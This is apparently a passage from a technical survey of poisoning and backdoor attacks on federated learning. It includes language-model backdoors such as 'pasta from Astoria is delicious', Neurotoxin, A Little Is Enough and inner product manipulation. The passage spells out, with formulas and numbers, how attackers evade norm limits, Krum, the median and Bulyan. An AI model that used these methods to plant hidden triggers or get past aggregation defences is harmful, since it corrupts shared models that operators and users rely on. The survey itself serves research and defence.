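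The second task was closer to a real product. A network with ten million parameters learned to predict the next word from the posts of about 83,000 Reddit users, and the attacker wanted it to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Eight hostile users in 80,000 were enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. With mislabelled data alone, the attacker needed far more users, but the paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in its results. The attacker could also plant ten such sentences at once, each with at least 90% success, while reducing ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point.

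### Staying close to honest updates

A server that inspects individual updates could easily notice one scaled by 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a loss function with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first part measures errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. The second measures whatever the attacker expects the server to check, such as the distance from the current model. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the model less conspicuous but usually makes the attack less successful.

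Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, scaled only the malicious part of the update. Their single attacker among ten participants wanted one particular picture of a sandal, from the Fashion-MNIST collection of clothing images, to count as a sneaker. Multiplying the update by ten worked quickly. The shared model put 63% confidence in the wrong label in round 2 and 99% in round 4, and it still learned its ordinary task. But the attacker's own model was so inaccurate on ordinary images that a server testing each update would have rejected it in every round. They added two terms to the loss:

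$$\lambda\,L_{\text{target}}+L_{\text{own data}}+\rho\,\lVert u-\bar u_{\text{previous}}\rVert_2$$

Here $\lambda$ is the boost, set to 10. The second term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, and the third pulls the update $u$ towards the average of the other participants' updates in the previous round. This version passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds. A refinement that alternates between the goals passed in almost all of them. The attacker takes a step towards the sneaker label, multiplies that step by $\lambda$, and then takes ten steps that lower the other two terms.

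The two groups criticized each other's attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues objected that model replacement doesn't work until the model has nearly converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that it works in any round, but their measurements partly support the objection, since backdoors planted very early soon disappeared. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also pointed out that Bhagoji and colleagues' boosted attack targets a single image and has to be repeated in every round, because its effect fades with further training.

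The robust rules of the time offered little protection. Krum returns one participant's vector without averaging it, so an attacker whose vector is selected hardly needs to scale it up. In tests by Bhagoji and colleagues, Krum selected the hostile update in 26 of 40 rounds when it was scaled by only a factor of 2. Under the coordinate-wise median, the attack needed no scaling, and the model's confidence in the wrong label was close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The proofs behind these rules concern convergence, which a backdoor does not prevent. The small coordinated shifts that researchers introduced against the same rules in 2019 can also plant a backdoor.

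Robust rules had drawbacks even without an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the median lowered accuracy on the Reddit task from 19.3% to 16.2%. The median also requires the server to see each update, but many federated systems use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum.

### A limit on length

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, argued for a simpler defence. Since model replacement needs a very long update, the server can shorten every update that exceeds a limit $M$:

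$$u_i\;\leftarrow\;\frac{u_i}{\max(1,\lVert u_i\rVert_2/M)}$$

With a limit of 3, an update of length 60 shrinks to a twentieth of its size but keeps its direction. Cryptographic proofs could in principle enforce the limit without revealing any update to the server, though Sun and colleagues noted that efficient proofs were still a research problem.

If $n$ updates are weighted equally and each is limited to length $M$, one attacker can add at most $M/n$ to the average. Sun and colleagues had 30 participants per round, so limits of 3, 5 and 10 allowed an attacker to add at most 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33. They trained a digit classifier on EMNIST, which records who wrote each digit, and treated its 3,383 writers as the participants. One attacker took part in every round, making up 3.3% of that round's participants, and tried to make the model classify 7s by 30 particular writers as 1s. A limit of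 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, since 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A limit of 5 failed on its own but helped when the server also added a little random noise. Attacks were also weaker when fewer than 1% of participants were hostile.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) separately tested a limit of 10. On CIFAR-10, the limit cut backdoor success from 90% to 26% and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. But on Reddit text, three backdoors still succeeded 60 to 70% of the time.

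The server must keep $M$ large enough for honest updates to fit within it. If noise dominates these updates, their typical length is $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $\sigma$ is their spread in each coordinate. Attackers who make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the participants can then contribute about $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average per round, which grows with the size of the network just as the bias of the weak rules does.

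The limit also applies to one round at a time. In measurements by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, planting "pasta from Astoria is delicious" took an update of length 53.3, at a scaling factor of 80. Under a limit of 15, four hostile updates could add up to the same change, either in one round or over successive rounds if honest training undid none of it in between. With the rarer trigger "pasta from Astoria tastes", the length was 26.7, so two updates would be enough.

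Whether the push accumulates depends on how fast honest training removes it. As a rough model, suppose that the attacker adds $M/n$ in its chosen direction every round and that honest training removes a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift $s$. Then

$$s_{t+1}=(1-r)\,s_t+\frac{M}{n},\qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad s=\frac{M}{nr}.$$

With $M/n=0.1$ and honest training removing 10% of the shift per round, the shift never exceeds 1. If honest training removes only 1%, the shift can reach 10. The removal rate also determines how long the backdoor survives after the attacker leaves. Half the shift is gone in about 7 rounds at 10% and 69 rounds at 1%. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, honest participants held correctly labelled 7s from the same writers the attack targeted, so removal was probably fast. An attacker constrained by a length limit does better to look for changes that honest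 training does not remove.

### Inputs that honest data seldom contradict

Wang and colleagues chose inputs that a model would normally classify correctly but that almost no honest participant has, which they call *edge cases*. For CIFAR-10 they collected 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes and labelled them "truck". For digits they used 7s from old Swedish church records, labelled "1". In other attacks, a model learned to classify favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, or to complete sentences about Athens with something unpleasant.

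The standard CIFAR-10 test set has no Southwest planes, so misclassifying them doesn't lower measured accuracy. Honest participants also have no correctly labeled pictures of these planes, and training on such pictures would undo the change.

The weakest attacker in their study only supplies data, mixing the planes with ordinary images and training honestly. A stronger one controls the training and keeps its model within a distance $\delta$ of the current one. Whenever the model strays beyond $\delta$, the attacker pulls it back:

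$$w\;\leftarrow\;w_t+\delta\,\frac{w-w_t}{\lVert w-w_t\rVert_2}$$

If $\delta$ equals the server's limit, the server doesn't shorten the update, and the attacker has trained the best backdoor it can find at that length. Sun and colleagues had already stopped an attacker that used a similar technique, which suggests that this attack succeeded because of the rare inputs.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues started with a model at 77.68% accuracy. The attacker took part once every ten rounds, alongside nine honest participants, supplying 1% of the contributions. The paper plots success rates over hundreds of rounds. An attacker who controlled its own training got past every defence tested: a length limit of 2, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and weak noise. To get past Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median, which compare vectors, it had to shrink $\delta$ from 2 to 0.5 and keep reducing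 it during training. An attacker who only supplied data got past the length limit and the geometric median, but failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because its updates were too long. Across all five tasks, hostile shares of 0.5 to 1% were enough for the attack to succeed.

They also tested the explanation directly by giving some of the rare examples, correctly labelled, to honest participants. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest participants held a larger share of these examples. It was still fairly strong when they held half, so a few honest participants with such examples don't provide much protection.

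Defences that stop the attack can hurt honest participants with unusual data. When ten honest participants also had Southwest pictures, Krum never selected an update from any of them. In another test, an honest participant had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from the airline WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out but also discarded this participant's updates, and the model classified those planes poorly.

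### A trigger in several pieces

An attacker who controls several participants can divide the work among them. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), short for distributed backdoor attack, splits a trigger pattern of coloured bars into four pieces. Each hostile participant adds only its own piece to some training images and gives them the target label, so none trains on the complete pattern. The attacker later puts all four pieces on one image, and each pushes the model towards the target label. In one example, the model still classified a handwritten 4 as a 4 when any single piece was added, but as a 2 when all four were.

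A smaller pattern disturbs a participant's model less, so each hostile update lies closer to the honest ones. Splitting the trigger helped against the geometric median on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 kinds of images. The split version succeeded, while an attack in which every hostile participant used the whole trigger failed for at least 80 rounds. Splitting also helped against FoolsGold, a rule that gives less weight to participants who keep sending similar updates. By round 30 on MNIST, the split trigger had a success rate of 91.55%, compared with 2.91% for the whole one. The attacker had a great deal of power in these tests, because all the hostile participants joined every round. With a trigger in four pieces, they sent four of the ten updates.

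A second set of tests used model replacement, with one hostile participant in each of four rounds and a scaling factor of 100. On MNIST, the success rate fifty rounds later was still 89% for the split trigger and 21% for the whole one. The comparison isn't quite even, because the split-trigger attack had four scaled updates and the whole-trigger attack had one, though both altered about the same number of pixels.

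Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually dipped in the attack round and recovered within a few rounds. On Tiny ImageNet, a scaling factor of 110 made it dip to 2.75%, which any operator would notice. Sending all the scaled pieces in the same round also ruined the model, because their effects added up.

Like Wang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues found that attackers benefit from using inputs the model neglects. Using loan records, they built one trigger from fields that had little effect on the model's decisions and another from fields that had a large effect. After 20 rounds of honest training, the trigger built from low-effect fields still succeeded 85.72% of the time, compared with 0% for the other.

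### Coordinates that honest updates leave alone

Some parameters are rarely updated, just as some inputs rarely appear in the data. In the Reddit model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94% of the parameters were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words. A participant changes the embeddings only of words that occur in its own text, so hardly any participants change the embedding of a rare word that triggers a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack on these rare-word embeddings. A limit on the length of updates slowed the attack but did not much reduce its final success.

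*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any network. Most of the length of an honest average comes from a small share of its coordinates. The attacker looks up the change the server made in the previous round, marks the coordinates that changed most, and sets its own update to zero there. If the last change was (0.9, 0.02, −0.7, 0.01) and the attacker wants to send (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), it marks the first and third coordinates and sends (0, 0.3, 0, 0.3). In a real network it marks only the top few per cent, because marking more leaves too little freedom to learn the backdoor.

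Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's *lifespan* as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves in which the backdoor's success rate stays above 50%. In most tests, the attacker took part in a few dozen rounds, as one of ten participants in each, and supplied 0.2 to 1% of all contributions during training. The server limited the length of updates throughout, as tightly as it could without slowing honest training. Even the ordinary attack reached 100% success on the Reddit task within 40 attack rounds.

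| Reddit word prediction | Lifespan, ordinary attack | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 participants per round, 0.05% of contributions hostile | 56 | 154 |
| Server adds weak noise | 13 | 41 |

The gain is largest for the single common word, because honest users type it often and their updates would otherwise overwrite its backdoor. Neurotoxin reduced the model's ordinary accuracy no more than the attack it modifies, and the loss was minor for both. Noise added by the server shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor by 42% (from 70 rounds), compared with 26% for the ordinary attack. The coordinates Neurotoxin targets normally have little noise of their own, so the added noise affects them more.

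In tests by Zhang and colleagues, applying only the largest coordinates of each average weakened Neurotoxin but did not stop it, although this defence should be nearly ideal because the attack avoids those coordinates. The coordinate-wise median should also be hard for the attack to overcome, because one attacker in ten can barely move the middle value when honest values are all close to zero. But Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments with length limits and weak noise, partly because other robust rules take much more computation, so the attack lifespans they report mainly describe servers with light defences.

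### After the attacker leaves

Deployed models may keep training for a long time while an attacker takes part only briefly, so researchers in 2025 and 2026 have concentrated on how long backdoors survive. Simple backdoors still fade. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish, and treats model replacement as effective but less realistic.

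More careful designs last much longer. The attack in *SPA* (2025) makes the network represent triggered images internally as it represents genuine members of the target class. Honest training has to preserve that representation to keep classifying the class correctly, so it preserves the backdoor too. Three hostile participants were active between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and the attack's success rate then stayed over 90% for more than 900 rounds. The backdoor could last longer than that, since the experiment ended at round 3,000. The late start probably helped, because the backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted early in training disappeared quickly.

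*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compares several attacks on CIFAR-10 under FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, limits their length and adds noise. The attackers took part for 400 rounds, four times as many as in the *SPA* experiment, and then left. Success rates then declined gradually for Neurotoxin and a plain pixel pattern, but stayed high for a new attack that keeps adjusting its trigger during training.

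An attack with a high initial success rate doesn't necessarily last. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), a study of federated surveillance systems, success rates above 40% fell quickly once the attack stopped, but lower ones persisted for hundreds of rounds. The most durable version changed only a sparse set of coordinates under plain averaging, and its success rate never settled below 20% in 919 rounds of honest training.

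## Small coordinated shifts that outlier tests miss (2019)

Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all give little or no weight to values far from the rest, so they protect a model only if a hostile vector has to lie far out to do harm. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that vectors close to the rest can also do harm. This had seemed unlikely in 2018, because honest gradients are already noisy and a little extra randomness can even help training. But random errors largely cancel over time, while coordinated ones add up. Over 100 rounds, independent errors of 1σ in one coordinate come to about 10σ, while an error of 1σ that always has the same sign comes to 100σ.

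El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault's attack on Krum put its whole deviation into one coordinate, where Bulyan could detect it. Baruch and colleagues spread the deviation over all the coordinates. In a model with a million parameters, shifting every coordinate by one standard deviation moves the vector as far as shifting a single coordinate by 1,000 standard deviations.

### Choosing the size of the shift

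Baruch and colleagues assume that the training data are split at random among $n$ machines. The attacker controls $f$ of them and first runs the honest training procedure on each. From the results it computes a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every coordinate $j$. All the hostile machines then send the same vector, with entries

$$x_j=\mu_j+z\,\sigma_j .$$

The attacker pushes every parameter upwards rather than trying to cause a particular mistake, and it doesn't need to see anyone else's data.

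To choose $z$, Baruch and colleagues asked how far the hostile value can lie from the mean and still be the median. Suppose 24 of 50 machines are hostile. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest machines whose values happen to lie even farther out than its own. There would then be 24 honest values below the hostile ones and two above, and the median would be hostile. In general the attacker needs $s$ such machines and picks $z$ from the bell curve:

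$$s=\Big\lfloor\frac n2+1\Big\rfloor-f,\qquad \phi(z)=\frac{n-s}{n},$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. Here $s=2$ and $\phi(z)=48/50=0.96$, so $z=1.75$.

This is slightly too optimistic, because only 26 of the machines are honest, and 4% of 26 is about one machine. The chance that at least two lie above 1.75σ is only 28%. The reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, include a formula that counts only honest machines. It gives $\phi(z)=24/26$ and $z\approx1.43$, which raises the chance to 60%. Even if no honest value lies above the hostile ones, the median falls between the two highest honest values, which is still a large shift.

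### Why Krum prefers the hostile vector

Krum looks for a vector with close neighbours, and a small shift in every coordinate produces one. As before, honest contributions with independent noise lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. The hostile vector has a fixed shift instead of noise. Its squared distance to an honest vector is about $d\sigma^2$ from the honest noise plus $dz^2\sigma^2$ from the shift, which makes the distance

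$$\sigma\sqrt{d\,(1+z^2)} .$$

When $z$ is below 1, the hostile vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another. At $z=1$ the distances are equal, but the hostile vector still scores lower because the other hostile machines send identical copies of it. With 10 attackers among 51 participants, Krum scores each vector on its 39 nearest neighbours. A hostile vector has nine copies at distance zero and 30 honest neighbours, for a score of $30(1+z^2)d\sigma^2$. An honest vector scores about $78\,d\sigma^2$. Krum picks the vector with the lowest score, so it picks a hostile one up to about $z=1.26$.

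The four honest contributions from earlier, (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3), have an average of (3, 2) and a σ of 1.58 in each coordinate. An attacker who uses $z=1$ and shifts downwards sends (1.42, 0.42). Krum gives this vector a score of 7.4, while the best honest vector scores 10.4.

| Rule | Output | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (2.68, 1.68) | 0.45 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta=0.2$ | (2.47, 1.47) | 0.75 |
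| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 1) | 1.41 |
| Krum | (1.42, 0.42) | 2.24 |

The plain average, which one extreme vector can ruin, has the smallest bias here.

Bulyan's first stage can strengthen the attack. With 12 attackers among 51 participants, Bulyan uses Krum to select 27 vectors. If Krum picks all the hostile ones, their share rises from 24% to 44%. According to the first formula, 12 attackers among 51 can control the median with a shift of only 0.6σ, but 12 among 27 can do so with a shift of 1.45σ. Bulyan's second stage then averages the three values closest to the median in each coordinate, and twelve identical values near the median can easily fill those places.

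### Results on digits and photographs

Baruch and colleagues used the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as the Bulyan paper. They first measured how much damage a shift does if every participant applies it and the server takes a plain average:

| Shift in every coordinate | 0 | 0.5σ | 1σ | 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy (%) | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

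These are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so they favour the server. Accuracy falls more on CIFAR-10, which Baruch and colleagues attribute to the task's difficulty. On a harder task, participants' corrections vary more, which gives the attacker a larger σ to exploit.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, 20% of the 51 participants were hostile and used $z=1$. The falls in the table are relative to 59.6%. The last column gives the estimated shift in each coordinate of the output, assuming that honest values follow a bell curve and Bulyan's first stage selects every hostile vector.

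| Rule | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% | 1σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% | 0.9σ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% | 0.5σ |
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% | 0.2σ |

Krum did about as badly as if every participant had been hostile, as one would expect if it selected a hostile vector nearly every time. The trimmed mean in this test was the variant from Bulyan's second stage, which keeps the values nearest the median. It kept the hostile values and discarded many honest ones on the side away from them. The plain average did best because it kept every value, so the honest 80% of participants diluted the shift to a fifth of its size.

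The ranking was the same on MNIST, with 24% attackers and $z=1.5$. Krum again did worst because it selected the hostile vector, even though this shift exceeds the limit of about 1.36σ that the calculation above gives for 12 attackers in 51. Real contributions evidently scatter less regularly than that calculation assumes.

Krum was also vulnerable to much smaller groups of attackers, since it returns only one vector. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell by 33% when 5% of participants, or two or three machines, were hostile.

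A server can't solve the problem by going back to the plain average. Baruch and colleagues point out that the attacker could have one machine send an enormous vector, to corrupt the average if the server uses no defence, and have the others send the small shift.

### A backdoor within the honest range

The same range also has room for a backdoor. The attacker starts from its estimate of the honest average and trains on backdoor examples, with a penalty for moving any parameter too far:

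$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{w_j-\mu_j}{z\sigma_j}\right)^2 .$$

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used a similar loss, but this one measures each change relative to how much that parameter varies among honest participants. If $z\sigma_j$ is 0.002, a change of 0.001 adds 0.25 to the loss and a change of 0.004 adds 4. After training, the attacker cuts back any parameter still outside $\mu_j\pm z\sigma_j$, so a change of 0.004 becomes 0.002.

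In the tests, 12 of 51 participants were hostile, and both $z$ and $\alpha$ were 0.2. The trigger was a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the upper left corner, meant to make the model choose class 0.

| Rule | Attack success, MNIST (%) | Attack success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy, MNIST (%) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| Plain average | 36.9 | 7.3 | 96.0 | 59.1 |
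| Trimmed mean | 100 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 55.6 |
| Krum | 100 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 52.5 |
| Bulyan | 99.9 | 84.3 | 95.3 | 51.9 |

The backdoor barely reduced accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy by up to 13% of its original value. Baruch and colleagues think an operator might not notice this drop on a new task with no known standard for comparison. A second kind of backdoor, which targeted one particular image, worked more than 95% of the time during training and reduced accuracy less on CIFAR-10.

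The plain average again resisted the attack best, but only at this setting. With $z=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$ on MNIST, the attack succeeded on every triggered image under the plain average, and accuracy on ordinary images was still 95.6%.

### Close to the gradient but pointing uphill

The second attack of 2019 exploits a gap in the usual guarantees. Most proofs for robust rules limit the distance between the rule's output and the true gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argued that training depends on direction instead. If the true gradient is $g$ and the server takes a small step against the output $A$, with learning rate $\eta$, the loss changes by about

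$$-\eta\,\langle g,A\rangle,\qquad \langle g,A\rangle=\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_jA_j .$$

The sum $\langle g,A\rangle$ is the *inner product* of the two vectors. The loss falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. Suppose $g$ is (3, 2). An output of (2, −1) has the wrong sign in one coordinate, but the inner product is $6-2=4$, so the step still lowers the loss. An output of (1, −2) gives $3-4=-1$, so the step raises the loss.

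Xie and colleagues therefore count a rule as robust only if the inner product of $g$ with the rule's average output is never negative. A limit on distance is enough to ensure this only while the gradient is long. If the output lies at most $b$ from $g$, then

$$\langle g,A\rangle\;\ge\;\|g\|^2-b\,\|g\| ,$$

which is positive as long as $b$ is smaller than $\|g\|$. In the example $\|g\|$ is 3.6. The output (2, −1) is 3.2 away and has to point downhill, while (1, −2) is 4.5 away and has no such guarantee.

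In *inner product manipulation*, every hostile participant sends the honest average multiplied by a negative number, $-c$. The best $c$ for the attacker depends on the aggregation rule.

An attack on the coordinate-wise median needs a large $c$. Xie and colleagues give an example with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which has the opposite sign from the honest average. The server never outputs the attackers' values, but because both lie below the honest values, it chooses the lowest honest value.

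Their theorem for the median assumes $f$ attackers among $n=2f+1$ participants, the largest possible minority. If every hostile value lies below every honest one, the median is the smallest honest value, which is on average at least $\sigma/\sqrt f$ below the true gradient. The median therefore points uphill on average if the gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt f$ in every coordinate. With 12 attackers among 25 participants, this threshold is 0.29σ, which is the worst case for the attacker. If honest values follow a bell curve, the smallest of 13 is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack can reverse much larger gradients.

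Attackers need a small $c$ against Krum, because it would reject a vector far from the others. In another example by Xie and colleagues, six honest participants send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each −0.1 has two identical copies and two honest values close by, so its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1, although the honest average is 0.22.

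The theorem for Krum makes three assumptions. The attackers have the largest share Krum allows, $n=2f+3$. Every honest vector lies no farther from the honest average $\bar v$ than the length of $\bar v$. And any two honest vectors are at least $c\|\bar v\|$ apart. Krum then scores each vector on $f+1$ neighbours. For a hostile vector, $f-1$ of these are copies and two are honest vectors at a distance of at most $(2+c)\|\bar v\|$. An honest vector has $f+1$ neighbours that are all at least $c\|\bar v\|$ away. Krum is therefore certain to choose a hostile vector if

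$$2(2+c)^2\|\bar v\|^2\;<\;(f+1)\,c^2\|\bar v\|^2 .$$

The left side of the condition stays fixed as participants join, while the right side grows. The condition requires more than 20 honest participants for $c=1$, more than 52 for $c=0.5$, and more than 884 for $c=0.1$.

In practice, the attack needed far fewer. Xie and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, starting the attack after training had made some progress, and repeated each experiment ten times. They tested Krum with 11 attackers and 14 honest participants. It failed at $c=0.1$, 0.5 and 1, all outside the theorem's conditions, and withstood the attack at $c=10$. They tested the median with 12 attackers, and it failed at both $c=0.1$ and $c=10$. Training with the median stalled even at $c=0$, when the attackers sent only zeros, because the median of 25 values that include 12 zeros is never far from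 zero.

The plain average would have withstood the attack that defeated Krum at $c=0.1$. With eleven attackers, it would have been $(14-1.1)/25$, or 52%, of the honest average, so training would have continued in the same direction at about half the speed. At $c=10$, the attackers would have reversed the plain average, whereas Krum rejects their vectors.

Earlier tests missed these weaknesses because they used other attacks. Blanchard and colleagues also sent the reversed gradient to Krum, but multiplied it by a large number, which made it easy to reject. Yin and colleagues changed the labels of training images, which probably produced hostile values on both sides of the honest ones. Those values partly offset each other, whereas inner product manipulation puts all its hostile values on the harmful side.

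### Why both attacks are stronger near convergence

The gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, but the differences among honest participants remain, and both attacks scale with those differences.

A one-parameter model illustrates the attack in *A Little Is Enough*. Let the loss be $w^2/2$, so the gradient is $w$ and the best value is 0. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the server always selects a hostile contribution with $z=1$, which is $w+0.5$. At $w=10$ the server receives 10.5 instead of 10, which barely affects training. But training stops at $w=-0.5$ instead of 0, because the honest gradient there is $-0.5$ and cancels the shift. With a million parameters, each shifted by σ, the honest gradient at the stopping point would have length 1,000σ instead of zero.

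Inner product manipulation becomes easier for the same reason, since the gradient eventually falls below the median's threshold of $\sigma/\sqrt f$. Krum's proof doesn't help either, because with 11 attackers among 25 participants it requires the gradient to be 59 times as long as the typical error of an honest contribution. Xie and colleagues accept the earlier theorems as correct but argue that the theorems' conditions fail as training succeeds. Anything that reduces σ relative to the gradient weakens both attacks, so later defenders used momentum, a running average of each participant's gradients.

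### Large attacker shares and similar data

Most of these experiments gave the attacker control of a large share of the participants. Baruch and colleagues mainly used shares of 20 to 24%, and Xie and colleagues used 44 and 48%, close to the most that the rules allow. Later tests often used high shares too. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) reports large losses for Krum and the trimmed mean on MNIST with 30% attackers and $z=1.5$. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) includes a harder case for the attacker, with one hostile participant among 41, and searches for the most damaging scale.

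The formula for $z$ works poorly when attackers are few. With two attackers among ten participants, the version that counts only honest machines gives $z=0$, which means no shift. *FedSECA* (2024), which studies training among a few institutions, found the formula ineffective and set $z$ by hand at slightly above 1. Baruch and colleagues had already used a larger value than their formula gives. They chose 1.5 instead of 0.6 for 12 attackers among 51, though 1.5 fits only the second stage of Bulyan. The formula is better treated as a rough starting point than as a limit, because an attacker can do damage without fully controlling the median.

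One NeurIPS reviewer also noted that the paper didn't state whether the 12 attackers in the experiments had used only their own data, which matters because the attack's main practical advantage is that it needs no other data. Another asked about DRACO, a defence the paper hadn't tested, in which several machines compute the same gradients so that the server can correct false ones. DRACO doesn't depend on how much honest vectors vary, but it requires machines to share data, which federated learning rules out. The NeurIPS summary of the reviews added that some of the defeated rules may still be robust in the setting their designers had in mind. That is a fair point about the theorems, but the experiments show that honest vectors already vary too much in ordinary image training for the rules to work well.

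Both papers also assumed that honest participants draw from the same data. Similar data help the attacker estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from its own machines, but they also keep $\sigma$ small. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) explains that when participants' data differ, honest updates spread out, and a robust rule may reject unusual honest participants while accepting hostile ones that resemble them. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of training among hospitals, reports that such differences lower the share of attackers that robust rules can tolerate to well below one half. The original experiments may therefore understate the danger in federated learning if the attacker can still estimate the honest average well.

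Both attacks leave regularities that distance tests ignore, so they are detectable in principle. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) measures how updates change when the server compresses them. On CIFAR-10, *A Little Is Enough* differed from honest updates mainly in how concentrated the compressed update was, and inner product manipulation differed mainly in how much error the compression introduced. No single measurement separated every attack from honest updates.

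## Attacks computed against a known averaging rule (2020 onwards)

The 2019 attacks follow fixed recipes in which the attacker picks one number, the size of the shift or the multiplier, largely by rule of thumb. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can do better by simulating it. The attacker estimates what the honest participants will send, adds a malicious vector, computes what the server would return, and adjusts the vector until the output is as harmful as possible. At a security conference in 2020, Fang and colleagues presented attacks that formulated this as an optimisation problem and solved it for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median.

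### Pushing against the honest change

Let $u$ be the update the server would apply in a round if everyone were honest, and $u'$ the update it applies under attack. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the honest update would raise parameter $j$, and −1 if it would lower it. The attacker chooses its vectors $x_1,\dots,x_f$ to solve

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_f}\;\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j\,(u_j-u'_j).$$

Suppose $u$ is (3, 2), so both signs are 1. An attack that changes the output to (2.33, 1.33) scores 0.67 + 0.67 ≈ 1.33. One that changes it to (3.67, 1.33) causes the same bias but scores zero, because it speeds up one parameter's change as much as it slows the other's. Fang and colleagues also tried maximising the bias alone, which worked about as well against Krum but much worse against the trimmed mean and the median. This supports the argument in *Fall of Empires* that direction matters more than distance.

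An attacker with full knowledge can attack the trimmed mean without a search. If the honest update would raise a parameter, every hostile participant sends a value below the smallest honest one, and if it would lower the parameter, they send a value above the largest. The server trims the hostile values, but it also trims an equal number of honest values from the other end, which moves the average. With the honest contributions (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3), adding one hostile vector below (1, 0) in both coordinates makes the trimmed mean return (2.33, 1.33). Lower values have no further effect, so the attacker stays within a factor of two of the extreme honest value to avoid standing out.

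The same calculation works for larger groups. With 20 attackers among 100 participants, the server discards the 20 hostile values and the 20 highest honest ones, then averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the result is 0.42σ below their average in every coordinate. The same hostile values lower the median by 0.32σ.

With partial knowledge, the attacker trains honestly on its own 20 machines and uses the results to estimate each sign $s_j$ and, from their spread, roughly where the honest values end. It then sends values between three and four standard deviations from its estimated mean. If the honest values follow a bell curve, all 80 lie inside three standard deviations on that side about 90% of the time. The signs are harder to guess, and on MNIST, with a neural network and the trimmed mean, the attacker got 76% of them right. If every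 coordinate moves by the same amount, the 24% of wrong guesses cancel an equal share of the correct ones, leaving about half the intended push.

Attacking Krum takes a different approach because Krum returns one participant's vector whole. Fang and colleagues consider only hostile updates of the form $-\lambda s$, in which every entry has the same size $\lambda$ and the opposite sign to the honest change. One hostile participant sends this vector, and the others send near-copies so that it has close neighbours. The attacker starts with $\lambda$ at an upper limit derived by Fang and colleagues and halves it until Krum would select the vector. An attacker who sees only its own machines runs Krum on their honest updates plus the hostile one. If Krum doesn't pick the hostile update at any $\lambda$ tried, the attacker adds another copy of it and tries again.

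### What knowing the rule is worth

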